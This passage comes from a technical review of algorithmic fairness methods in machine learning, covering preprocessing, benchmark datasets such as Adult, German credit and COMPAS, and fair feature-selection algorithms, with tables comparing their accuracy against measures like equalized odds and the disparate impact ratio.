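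In the German credit data, about 190 of the 1,000 applicants belong to the younger group, and 58 percent of those have a good credit record. A test set containing a third of the data therefore has about 37 creditworthy young applicants. If a classifier's true positive rate for them is 0.8, chance will typically move the measured rate by 6 or 7 percentage points in either direction. A paper that reports results from a single split could present a difference of that size as an improvement.

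*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2024) measured this variation over ten runs of an ordinary classifier. On the German credit data, the gap in true positive rates between age groups averaged 8.3 points, with a standard deviation of 6.1. On a census data set with 195,665 records, the gap between racial groups averaged 6.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Most of the paper's 45,079 experiments tested methods that build fairness into training, so they don't rank preprocessing methods.

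Friedler and colleagues also found that many fairness measures are correlated, with those based on selection rates forming one cluster and those based on error rates another. They recommend reporting group error rates with either the disparate impact ratio or the parity difference, rather than inventing new measures. This is sensible for describing how current methods behave, but correlation across runs doesn't make the criteria interchangeable. The study also found a clear tradeoff on the Adult dataset between true positive rates and a form of calibration.

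### Ordinary data preparation

Changes made to data for reasons unrelated to fairness can also affect fairness measures. Biswas and Rajan collected 37 real machine-learning pipelines with 69 preparation steps, such as filling in missing values or rescaling columns. To isolate the effect of one step, they trained the pipeline with and without it and identified the people whose decision changed. They then calculated the net share of each group that gained a favourable decision and subtracted the share for group A = 1 from the share for group A = 0.

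Deleting incomplete records was one of the harmful steps. In Adult, 7.4 percent of rows have a missing value, and minority groups often have more missing values, so deletion can shrink their share of the training data. In the study's Titanic passenger data, 20.2 percent of rows are incomplete. Two pipelines that deleted these rows became less fair, while two that filled in averages or common values did better. Another pipeline extracted titles such as Mr and Mrs from passengers' names to improve its predictions of who survived, which gave the classifier a nearly perfect proxy for sex.

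Popular fairness toolkits, including AIF360, delete incomplete records by default, according to Biswas and Rajan. A benchmark that uses such a toolkit therefore alters the data before it tests any fairness method. Two studies can report different scores for the same method because they cleaned the data differently.

### Preprocessing compared with other methods

Cruz and Hardt's study of 11,000 models included two preprocessing methods, learned fair representations and a correlation remover, which strips out the part of each feature that is linearly related to the protected attribute. Both gave poor combinations of accuracy and equalized odds. Learned fair representations could nearly equalise error rates, but lost much accuracy in doing so. On two of the five census tasks, however, the correlation remover happened to produce the most accurate underlying score, which Cruz and Hardt could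 then post-process with separate cutoffs. They did not test reweighing or the disparate impact repair.

By contrast, *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning* (2021) proves that preprocessing outperforms post-processing under some mild assumptions. The two results are compatible, because a proof about the best possible preprocessing doesn't show that existing methods come close to it. Cruz and Hardt's evidence is more relevant to a bank choosing among existing tools.

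ABCFair tested four preprocessing methods, five that change training, and one post-processing method that sets a separate cutoff for each group. Its main census task was predicting who has public health insurance. The researchers considered sex, age and race separately and used the largest violation. Without any fairness method, one group's selection rate differed from the overall rate by half, a violation of 0.50. The table shows the best accuracy each method reached within a given limit. A dash means no version of the method met the limit.

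| Method | Violation at most 0.10 | At most 0.30 | At most 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data repair | – | – | 78.9% |
| Relabelling | – | – | 78.9% |
| Resampling | – | – | 78.8% |
| Learned fair representations | – | – | – |
| Exponentiated gradient (changes training) | 49.6% | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| Separate cutoffs (post-processing) | 77.5% | 78.3% | 78.9% |

The unmodified model was 78.8 percent accurate, so setting separate cutoffs greatly improved parity while reducing accuracy by about one percentage point. None of the preprocessing methods achieved that improvement in parity. The comparison is somewhat hard on them because they can't target several protected attributes separately, though the method that sets separate cutoffs can't either.

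The ranking reverses if one evaluates scores instead of yes/no decisions. Separate cutoffs lowered the AUC from 0.81 for the unmodified model to about 0.70, while a method designed for scores did not lower it. A bank that automates its decisions should use the comparison based on decisions, and one whose loan officers see the score should use the comparison based on scores.

Every method also scores worse when people are divided into more groups. In Cruz and Hardt's income task, the most accurate model violated equalized odds by 0.16 with two racial groups and 0.38 with four. A method that passes a test comparing white and nonwhite applicants may therefore fail one that uses more racial groups.

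Most benchmarks report a tradeoff between fairness and accuracy, but they measure accuracy against labels that may themselves be biased. ABCFair includes one data set that avoids this problem. People guessed how well 856 pupils would do at school, and the researchers trained classifiers on these guesses but could also test them against the pupils' real results. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the guesses but more accurate when measured against the real results, and the methods that had looked best on the guesses did worse on the real results. This is one small data set, but it suggests that part of the usual tradeoff arises because fairer classifiers reproduce less of the bias in the labels.

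Defrance and colleagues point out that only someone with access to the training data can use any preprocessing method. An employer that screens applicants with a language model bought from another company can't reweigh the model's training data. The employer can still calculate each group's selection rate and adjust the cutoffs where the law allows.

### How the disparate impact repair scores on other criteria

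The repair is meant to equalize selection rates, and its effect on the other measures depends on the classifier's accuracy. Suppose the first bank fully repairs its score and approves 65 percent of each group, which keeps the total number of loans the same.

| | Disparate impact ratio | Parity difference | Equal opportunity difference | Average odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0.63 | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.22 |
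| After full repair | 1.00 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.06 |

Repair brings all four measures closer to their ideal values, which may partly explain why Friedler and colleagues found the measures so closely related. But it overshoots equal opportunity, since repayers in group A = 1 now have a lower chance of a loan than repayers in group A = 0. A partial repair would have satisfied equal opportunity better. A perfect predictor starts with an equal opportunity difference of 0, so any repair that changes its selection rates can only worsen this measure or leave it at 0.

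The consistency score depends on which features the analyst uses to find neighbours. After repair in the test-score example, a man and a woman who both scored 500 get different answers. If the analyst finds neighbours by the original scores, as Zemel and colleagues do, the repair lowers consistency. If the analyst uses the repaired scores, the man and the woman are no longer neighbours, so the measure doesn't count their different answers as inconsistent. Choosing the features therefore means deciding whether the man and the woman are alike, which is the same question as in the dispute about the metric.

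In the comparison by Friedler and colleagues, the repair was one reasonable option among several. The ratio it achieved varied across splits of the data but did not depend much on the classifier or on how the researchers coded race. Accuracy depended more on both. With a support vector machine, the repair was consistently more accurate when race was coded only as white or nonwhite. Friedler and colleagues suspect that the repair preserves more information when each group is large. On the Adult dataset, correcting for race and sex together gave a ratio between those from correcting for each alone.

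ABCFair's "Data Repairer" comes from another toolkit but also aims to remove the connection between the features and the protected attribute. It did poorly on equal opportunity. With sex, age and race treated separately, the unmodified model had a violation of 0.22, and no version of the repairer brought it down to 0.20. With combined groups, such as older Black women, the repairer kept the violation within 0.30, compared with 0.31 for the unmodified model, and AUC fell from 0.812 to 0.802. An employer that wants equal true positive rates should therefore not rely on repair.

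### The standard data sets

A large share of this literature uses the Adult, German credit or COMPAS data sets, none of which is a good basis for choosing a method.

The German credit records are few, date from 1973 to 1975, and contain coding errors that make it impossible to recover applicants' sex accurately. Cruz and Hardt left them out of their study partly because of these errors, but other benchmarks, including Friedler and colleagues', still derive sex from the file. The usual alternative is to compare age groups split at 25, a cutoff researchers chose because it produced the most discrimination. A method that reduces the gap between these groups may do little when the cutoff is different.

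Cruz and Hardt also avoided COMPAS, citing biased measurements and label leakage, where some features reveal the outcome the classifier is supposed to predict. Other problems, described earlier, include ProPublica's error in assembling the data and the use of arrests as the outcome.

Adult is larger and comes from the 1994 US census, but its task, predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, doesn't correspond to a decision that affects them. Equal opportunity on Adult means that the classifier correctly identifies the same share of high-earning women as of high-earning men, which is very different from giving creditworthy people the same chance of a loan. The base rates also depend on an arbitrary income cutoff.

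Studies that use the same data set often use different versions of it. Kamiran and Calders used 48,842 Adult records, Han and colleagues used 45,222, and Friedler and colleagues used about 30,000 after discarding the official test file and incomplete rows. Han and colleagues found that five papers reported accuracies on Adult ranging from 68 to 85 percent. Some of that range may reflect different definitions of accuracy, since Feldman and colleagues usually gave both outcomes equal weight. But a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone is right about 76 percent of the time, so a fairness method with an ordinary accuracy of 70 percent would be less accurate than making the same prediction for everyone.

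Newer studies use much larger files from the American Community Survey, an annual US census survey. The income task alone has 1.6 million records, which largely removes the problem of unstable splits. But Han and colleagues judged three of the five tasks to have too little bias for testing fairness methods, at least between men and women and between racial groups. One of the three is the health insurance task used for ABCFair's main results. On that task, an ordinary classifier's selection rates differed by only 2.1 points between the sexes and 0.5 points between racial groups. The large violations in ABCFair probably come from age or from smaller racial groups, so its ranking of methods may not apply to employers or lenders mainly concerned about sex or race.

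## How feature-selection methods score on the criteria

Feature selection means choosing which features a classifier may use. The simplest method leaves out the protected attribute, but it fails when other features encode the same information. More careful methods check whether each remaining feature helps predict the outcome and whether it reveals a person's group. A bank can keep a feature that only predicts repayment and drop one that only reveals the group, but it is harder to decide what to do with a feature that does both.

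### How dropping a feature can widen the gap

Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each group, and half of each group would repay. The bank knows who has a good credit history and who has a record of paying rent on time. In group A = 1, 45 of the 50 repayers and 10 of the 50 defaulters have a good credit history, and nobody has a rent record. Fewer people in group A = 0 have ever borrowed, so only 15 repayers and 5 defaulters have a good credit history. Another 30 repayers and 5 defaulters in that group have a rent record. The bank approves anyone with a good credit history or a rent record.

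| Features used | True positive rates (A = 1, A = 0) | False positive rates (A = 1, A = 0) | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history and rent record | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.20, 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Credit history only | 0.90, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.36 |

Everyone with a rent record belongs to group A = 0, so a developer looking for proxies for group membership would remove that feature first. But it is also the only feature that identifies most of the group's repayers. If the bank removes it, its decisions no longer satisfy equalized odds or statistical parity.

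This problem also occurs in practice. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites one earlier study in which adding features could improve fairness and another, by Biswas and Rajan, in which selecting a subset often made classifiers less fair. A selection method therefore has to consider what each feature contributes to the classifier as well as how much it reveals about the protected attribute.

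### Asking people which features are fair to use

Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues use people's moral judgments to select features. As Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, people judge a feature's volitionality (whether a person chose it), reliability, privacy and relevance. The developer can remove the features that people agree are unfair to use, then measure how much accuracy the classifier loses.

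The method aims for a fair process rather than equal rates, so it is useful for objections that can't be expressed with a confusion matrix, such as that a court should not hold a defendant's family history against them. But people can't tell from a list of features which ones together reveal a person's group. Galhotra and colleagues make the related criticism that the method does not use the data to measure how relevant a feature is.

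### Scoring accuracy and discrimination separately

In *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021) calculate two scores for each feature from the data alone, without choosing a classifier. Both scores use mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are unrelated.

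The accuracy of a set of features X_S is the information about the outcome that would be lost without it:

accuracy(X_S) = I(Y; X_S | A, all other features)

Its discrimination is a product of three terms:

discrimination(X_S) = SI(Y; X_S, A) × I(X_S; A) × I(X_S; A | Y)

The first term, SI, is the information about the outcome that the features share with the protected attribute. The second measures how much the features reveal about a person's group, and the third measures how much they reveal about it among people with the same outcome. If the classifier's decision replaces X_S, the second term is zero under statistical parity and the third is zero under equalized odds.

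The terms are multiplied, so satisfying either criterion is enough for a perfect score. The self-fulfilling prophecy described earlier, in which a bank approves good customers in one group and bad ones in the other, would have a discrimination of zero because its selection rates are equal.

To score a feature, the method adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages how much the measure rises when that feature is added. This average is called the Shapley value. It handles duplicates sensibly. If a bank has only two features and they are identical, removing either one doesn't lower the measure, but the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. The drawback is that the method has to evaluate every subset of the features, which means 32 subsets for five features and more than a million for twenty.

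Khodadadian and colleagues first tried the scores on invented data.

| Feature | Accuracy score (× 100) | Discrimination score (× 10 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 2.79 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 4.47 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 3.12 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 1.43 |

They then trained a neural network 100 times with each feature left out in turn. Dropping feature 1 brought the groups' predictions closest together, and dropping feature 3 or 4 raised the error most, as expected from the scores. This is an easy case, because the most discriminatory feature contributes almost nothing to accuracy.

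In the COMPAS records, the protected attribute was race and the outcome was arrest within two years. A feature's overall score is its accuracy score minus α times its discrimination score, where the developer chooses α. The last column shows the value of α at which each overall score falls to zero.

| Feature | Accuracy score (× 100) | Discrimination score (× 1 million) | α at which the overall score is zero |
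|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 3.61 | 5.05 | 7,200 |
| Length of stay | 1.83 | 2.31 | 7,900 |
| Age | 1.79 | 6.09 | 2,900 |
| Gender | 0.42 | 1.68 | 2,500 |
| Charge degree | 0.17 | 1.39 | 1,200 |

Prior offences and age have the highest discrimination scores, and dropping either one reduced the difference between the groups' predictions more than dropping any other feature. But if developers raise α and drop each feature when its overall score becomes negative, they will drop charge degree and gender first, even though these have the lowest discrimination scores. Prior offences will be among the last features dropped because they predict arrest so well. The method therefore shows the tradeoff clearly, but α has no obvious meaning, and whoever sets it still has to make the main decision.

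The experiments did not include rival methods. They also measured bias only by comparing the two groups' predictions, so they tested something close to statistical parity rather than the equalized odds part of the score.

### Removing or shuffling a feature

A more direct approach is to retrain the classifier without a feature and measure how its fairness changes. *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (Little, Navarro and colleagues, 2026) proposes two versions. Occlusion removes the feature, while permutation shuffles its values among people, which breaks its link with the outcome but keeps the overall mix of values. In both cases, the score is the bias after the change minus the bias before it, so a negative score means that the feature made the classifier less fair.

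Retraining a model for every feature is slow when there are many features, so Little and colleagues train 2,000 small models, each on a random fifth of the records and a random fifth of the features. A feature's occlusion score compares the average bias of the models trained without it with the average bias of all the models.

In a simulation with ten features, the two that differed between groups received strongly negative fairness scores under both versions. On the Adult dataset, the worst feature was the relationship status "husband", which reveals sex almost by definition. Hours worked per week was both biased and important for accuracy. On the German credit dataset, the loan's duration and amount were predictive without increasing bias, but the protected attribute was gender, which the dataset doesn't record reliably.

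Scoring features one at a time works poorly with redundant encodings, because a classifier that loses one feature can use a duplicate. The small models reduce this problem, since about four fifths of them also lack the duplicate. But the score then applies to a collection of small models, and a bank that uses all its features in one model may get a different result.

Little and colleagues used statistical parity in all their experiments, but the method works with any fairness measure. A bank that cares about equal opportunity should recalculate the scores using the gap in true positive rates. In the rent record example, removing the feature would widen that gap by 0.6, so the occlusion score would show that the feature helps.

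### Causal selection with admissible features

Causal methods try to identify why a feature is linked to the group. Galhotra and colleagues ask the developer to list admissible features, through which the protected attribute may legitimately affect the decision. In a loan application, these might include the type of loan a person requests. The classifier is fair if changing a person's group, while holding the admissible features fixed by intervention, would not change the chance of any decision. Like the path-specific criterion described earlier, this definition depends on a moral judgment about which influences are acceptable.

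Their algorithm SeqSel doesn't need a causal graph. It uses conditional independence tests, which check whether two variables are still related among people who are alike in other respects, and it has two phases:

1. Keep each feature that is independent of the protected attribute given some subset of the admissible features.
2. Of the rest, keep each feature that is independent of the outcome given the admissible features and those kept in phase 1.

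Suppose sex affects the type of loan people choose, and the loan type determines the fee. The fee passes phase 1 because it adds no information about sex once the loan type is known. Hair length fails phase 1 but passes phase 2 if it doesn't help predict repayment. A postcode that helps predict both race and repayment fails both phases, so SeqSel drops it.

The second phase is guaranteed to be safe only with the best possible classifier, which would ignore features that do not help prediction. Galhotra and colleagues found that several features from phase 2 did influence their trained classifiers, so the guarantee does not apply to those features.

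A faster version, GrpSel, tests all the features together. If the whole set passes, GrpSel keeps it. Otherwise, it splits the set in half at random and tests each half. This saves many tests when only a few features are biased. GrpSel also wrongly drops fewer features. In simulated data with 1,000 features, SeqSel dropped about 47 that were independent of the protected attribute, while GrpSel dropped fewer than five.

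The table shows how strongly the protected attribute was linked to the recorded outcomes and to GrpSel's decisions, after accounting for the admissible features. The measure is conditional mutual information, and zero is ideal.

| Data set and protected attribute | Admissible features | Link to recorded outcomes | Link to decisions | Tests by SeqSel | Tests by GrpSel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure, race | Arthritis diagnosis | 0.015 | 0 | 343 | 247 |
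| German credit, age | Account status | 0.018 | 0.002 | 525 | 81 |
| COMPAS, race | Prior convictions, age, charge severity | 0.010 | 0 | 257 | 83 |
| Adult, gender | Hours, occupation, age, education | 0.030 | 0.010 | 125 | 23 |

The experiments also measured accuracy and the gaps between groups in true and false positive rates. Using every feature gave the highest accuracy and the largest gaps. GrpSel and SeqSel lost little accuracy and had smaller gaps than a method that dropped the features most useful for predicting the protected attribute.

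COMPAS was the exception, with a larger remaining gap in error rates despite its perfect score in the table. Prior convictions are linked to race, and the developer had declared them admissible. This result contradicts Galhotra and colleagues' claim that causal fairness implies group fairness. A classifier can satisfy their causal criterion but fail equalized odds whenever an admissible feature differs between groups. Likewise, on Adult, a classifier may treat men and women differently because of their occupations and still count as fair.

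### Causal selection without admissible features

Ling, Xu and colleagues (2023) object that nobody has clear rules for choosing admissible features, and that a different choice can reclassify an unfair feature as fair. Their algorithm, FairCFS, uses Markov blankets instead. A variable's Markov blanket is the smallest set of features that makes all the others irrelevant to predicting it. FairCFS finds the blankets of the outcome and the protected attribute, then keeps the features in the outcome's blanket that are independent of the protected attribute, given all or part of the protected attribute's blanket.

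This condition is weaker than it looks, because every feature outside the protected attribute's blanket is by definition independent of that attribute given the blanket. Suppose group membership affects where people live, neighbourhood affects income, and income affects repayment. The protected attribute's blanket is then neighbourhood, and the outcome's blanket is income. FairCFS keeps income because it is independent of group membership given neighbourhood. But neighbourhood is not an input to the classifier, and income alone still differs between the groups.

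Ling and colleagues compared FairCFS with six causal selection methods that ignore fairness, including CFS, and with SeqSel and Auto, a search method described below. Each cell in the table gives a logistic regression's accuracy, then its gap in selection rates, both in percent.

| Data set and protected attribute | CFS | Auto | SeqSel | FairCFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, age | 72.7, 10.8 | 69.9, 11.6 | 69.8, 7.2 | 69.8, 1.2 |
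| COMPAS, gender | 67.6, 24.1 | 67.9, 24.2 | 63.0, 10.4 | 57.2, 3.5 |
| Credit card clients, gender | 80.6, 2.6 | 79.7, 3.1 | 77.9, 0.0 | 77.9, 0.0 |
| Law school, race | 89.2, 0.6 | 89.0, 0.0 | 89.0, 0.1 | 89.0, 0.0 |
| Online university courses, gender | 68.6, 1.3 | 68.7, 1.9 | 68.1, 0.9 | 68.0, 0.0 |
| School mathematics, gender | 91.9, 13.0 | 81.3, 18.2 | 82.1, 9.5 | 91.9, 13.6 |
| School Portuguese, gender | 92.8, 6.0 | 86.9, 9.1 | 87.5, 9.4 | 92.8, 5.7 |

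FairCFS has or ties for the smallest gap on six of the seven data sets, and Ling and colleagues describe its accuracy as comparable to that of other methods. But its gaps on the credit card, law school and university data are zero to four decimal places. Over ten rounds of cross-validation, that almost certainly means the classifier gave everyone the same answer. On German credit, it is no more accurate than approving everyone, which is right about 70 percent of the time. On COMPAS, it is only slightly more accurate than predicting that nobody reoffends, which is right about 55 percent of the time.

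On the two school data sets, where the classifier clearly remained useful, FairCFS hardly changed the gap in selection rates compared with CFS, and on the mathematics set it increased the false positive gap from 8.7 to 14.4 points. These data sets are small, with 395 and 649 pupils, and Ling and colleagues note that independence tests are unreliable on small samples. Still, most of the improvement in fairness seems to come from removing so much information that the classifier can no longer tell people apart.

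The results also depend on the classifier. With k-nearest neighbours, which gives each person the most common outcome among similar people in the training data, FairCFS was 37 percent accurate on the credit card data, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

### Searching for accurate and fair features

Search methods try many sets of features and keep the ones with the best combination of accuracy and fairness. *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning* (Belitz, Jiang and Bosch, 2021) introduces an "unfairness weight", which sets how much unfairness counts relative to accuracy. Its method, called Auto in the table above, starts by training a classifier on each feature separately, then keeps adding features to the best ones.

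*Automated Feature Engineering for Algorithmic Fairness* (Salazar, Neutatz and Abedjan, 2021) presents FairExp, which also constructs new features from existing ones. Removing a feature linked to the group can reduce accuracy, but a constructed feature may recover some of the useful information without the link. On three data sets, FairExp was more accurate than other fairness methods and about as fair or fairer. Njoku, Abelló and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of search to many-objective optimization, which handles more competing goals.

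Zawad and Washington (2024), in *Evaluating Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, built the disparate impact ratio into the search. They rank the features separately for men and women with six standard methods and average the rankings. Then they add features in that order and stop at the set with the highest value of

½ × balanced accuracy + ½ × (1 − |1 − disparate impact ratio|)

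They compared the result with the same number of features chosen only for their correlation with the outcome.

| Data set | Disparate impact ratio | Equalized odds gap | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease, 83 people | 1.18 → 0.98 | −0.07 → 0.05 | 83% → 76% |
| Brain tumours, 839 people | 1.31 → 1.17 | 0.10 → 0.02 | 76% → 88% |
| Coronary artery disease, 6,611 records | 0.82 → 0.86 | −0.07 → −0.04 | 70% → 71% |

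The 12-point gain on brain tumours probably means that the comparison method chose poor features, since restricting the search to fair sets cannot raise the best possible accuracy. The Parkinson's dataset is too small to support a strong conclusion, as the disparate impact ratio had a standard deviation of 0.40 before selection and 0.21 after. That ratio is also a strange target for a diagnosis, since even a perfect test will not have a ratio of 1 if the disease is more common in men.

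Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness-Aware Streaming Feature Selection with Causal Graphs*, compared FairExp with several other methods, including their own, SFCF, which is for companies that keep acquiring new features. SFCF drops every feature linked to the protected attribute. It then restores features that had seemed redundant only because a dropped feature supplied the same information, as long as they aren't linked to the protected attribute themselves. The table averages the results over five data sets. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

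| Method | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 79.2% | 0.22 |
| All except the protected attribute | 78.5% | 0.15 |
| Relabelling | 77.4% | 0.25 |
| Reweighing | 76.6% | 0.11 |
| Capuchin (adds and removes records) | 73.0% | 0.25 |
| FairExp | 67.4% | 0.13 |
| SFCF | 74.8% | 0.10 |

SFCF has the smallest average gap, but reweighing comes close and is almost two points more accurate. In statistical tests of the gap, SFCF beat reweighing on one data set, lost on one and tied on three. A developer who can change the training weights therefore has little reason to prefer SFCF, unless new features arrive too often to retrain on all of them. On one data set, SFCF kept only one of the 12 features, and accuracy fell from 68 to 55 percent.

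FairExp did much worse here than in its designers' experiments. The two papers used it in different settings, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. Its running time is a clearer disadvantage. On the data set with 123 features, FairExp took more than seven days, while SFCF took about three seconds.

### When the data shift

A developer who finds that a selection step makes a classifier fairer will want to know whether it still does so next year. Monjezi and colleagues tested this for steps that ignore group membership. They inferred causal graphs from six data sets and used them to generate artificial data. Observed data often can't determine which way a causal arrow points, so several graphs fit equally well. A computer searched for pairs of similar data sets on which the same step had opposite effects on the true positive gap. (Their formula for the true positive rate, as printed,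 divides by everyone in the group instead of only those with a positive outcome, which is presumably a slip.)

Dropping working hours and marital status widened the gap by 0.15 on data generated from one graph for the Adult dataset. A second graph reversed the arrow between gender and occupation, and on data generated from it, dropping any of the tested feature sets narrowed the gap.

They also tested three standard selection tools. SelectKBest keeps a fixed number of the features most closely linked to the outcome, and SelectPercentile keeps the top 10 percent. SelectFpr keeps every feature whose link to the outcome passes a statistical test. The "Fpr" in its name stands for false positive rate, which here refers to chance links, not to wrongly approved borrowers. Each cell shows the change in the true positive gap on two similar data sets, using logistic regression. A positive number means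 the gap widened.

| Original data | SelectKBest | SelectFpr | SelectPercentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | +0.06, −0.04 | +0.05, −0.03 | +0.08, −0.07 |
| Law school, sex | +0.05, −0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 | +0.06, −0.02 |
| Heart disease, sex | +0.10, −0.14 | +0.10, −0.14 | +0.06, −0.33 |

SelectFpr was often the most stable, probably because nearly every feature in a large data set passes its test and is kept. When the researchers also changed the share of positive outcomes, SelectKBest widened the gap on the heart disease data by up to 0.16. Dropping race from COMPAS widened the gap by 0.09 in one case and narrowed it by 0.02 in another.

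These are worst cases, because the search looks for contradictions. The generated data also rely on linear models and assume that no hidden variable affects two features. But the experiment shows how little one can learn from a single data set. On the original data, the three tools never changed the gap by more than 0.05, so they looked much safer than they did on similar data.

Feature selection isn't unusually fragile in this respect. The researchers also tested a post-processing tool based on the method of Hardt and colleagues, and its effect was stable in only 5 of 15 cases.

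Galhotra and colleagues found that SeqSel and GrpSel kept an odds gap of zero when they changed how strongly the protected attribute affected the outcome through certain features, while the gap under earlier preprocessing methods grew by up to 15 percent. Their test did not change the causal structure itself. Monjezi and colleagues varied the direction of the causal arrows, but they did not test SeqSel or GrpSel. So it is still unclear how well causal selection works when the assumed causes are wrong.

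### Which criteria the studies measure

| Method | Designed for | Scored on |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination scores, Khodadadian and colleagues | Statistical parity and equalized odds | Difference between the groups' predictions |
| Occlusion and permutation, Little and colleagues | Any group measure | Statistical parity |
| SeqSel and GrpSel, Galhotra and colleagues | Causal fairness | Conditional mutual information, equalized odds |
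| FairCFS, Ling and colleagues | Causal fairness | Statistical parity, false positive gap |
| SFCF, Zhang and colleagues | Causal fairness and equalized odds | Equalized odds |
| Combined ranking, Zawad and Washington | Disparate impact ratio | Disparate impact ratio, statistical parity, equalized odds |
| Standard selection tools, Monjezi and colleagues | Accuracy | True positive gap |

These studies usually measure statistical parity and equalized odds. Only one reports the disparate impact ratio, and only the robustness study makes equal opportunity its main measure. The causal methods are mostly scored on group measures they were not designed to satisfy, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person in another group.

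None of the seven studies tests whether similar people receive similar decisions, even with the crude consistency score. Seven papers are too few to represent the field, but the omission is surprising because the choice of features also determines whom the classifier can treat differently. If the bank drops the rent record, the classifier can't distinguish a reliable tenant without a credit history from everyone else without one, so it has to treat them all the same, although a reasonable similarity metric might place them far apart.

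Testing this would require a similarity metric based on all the relevant features, including those the method drops, because a metric based only on the selected features would hide the problem. The judgments that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues collect could be a starting point, since people who say which features are fair to use have partly said which differences should count.

### When the only useful feature reveals the group

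Feature selection cannot produce a classifier that is both useful and fair if every feature that predicts the outcome also leads to unequal rates. The first bank in this report has only one score to keep or drop. If it drops the score, it has to treat everyone alike, and approving everyone is better than rejecting everyone.

| Bank's choice | Wrong decisions out of 200 | Satisfies equalized odds |
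|---|---|---|
| Keep the score | 40 | No |
| Drop the score and approve everyone | 82 | Yes |
| Keep the score and adjust the decisions | About 54 | Yes |

Adjusting the decisions is better than dropping the score because it uses part of the score's information, while feature selection must use all of it or none. But the law may forbid the bank to adjust decisions by group. Feature selection avoids this problem because the bank can choose its features once and then apply the same rule to everyone.

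A fairness score alone would rank approving everyone as highly as the adjusted decisions. Researchers could prevent this by reporting, next to each method's results, the accuracy of giving everyone the same answer. If a method is no more accurate than that, a gap of zero means only that the classifier has stopped distinguishing between people. The bank would do better to look for new features that predict repayment in both groups, as the rent record did.
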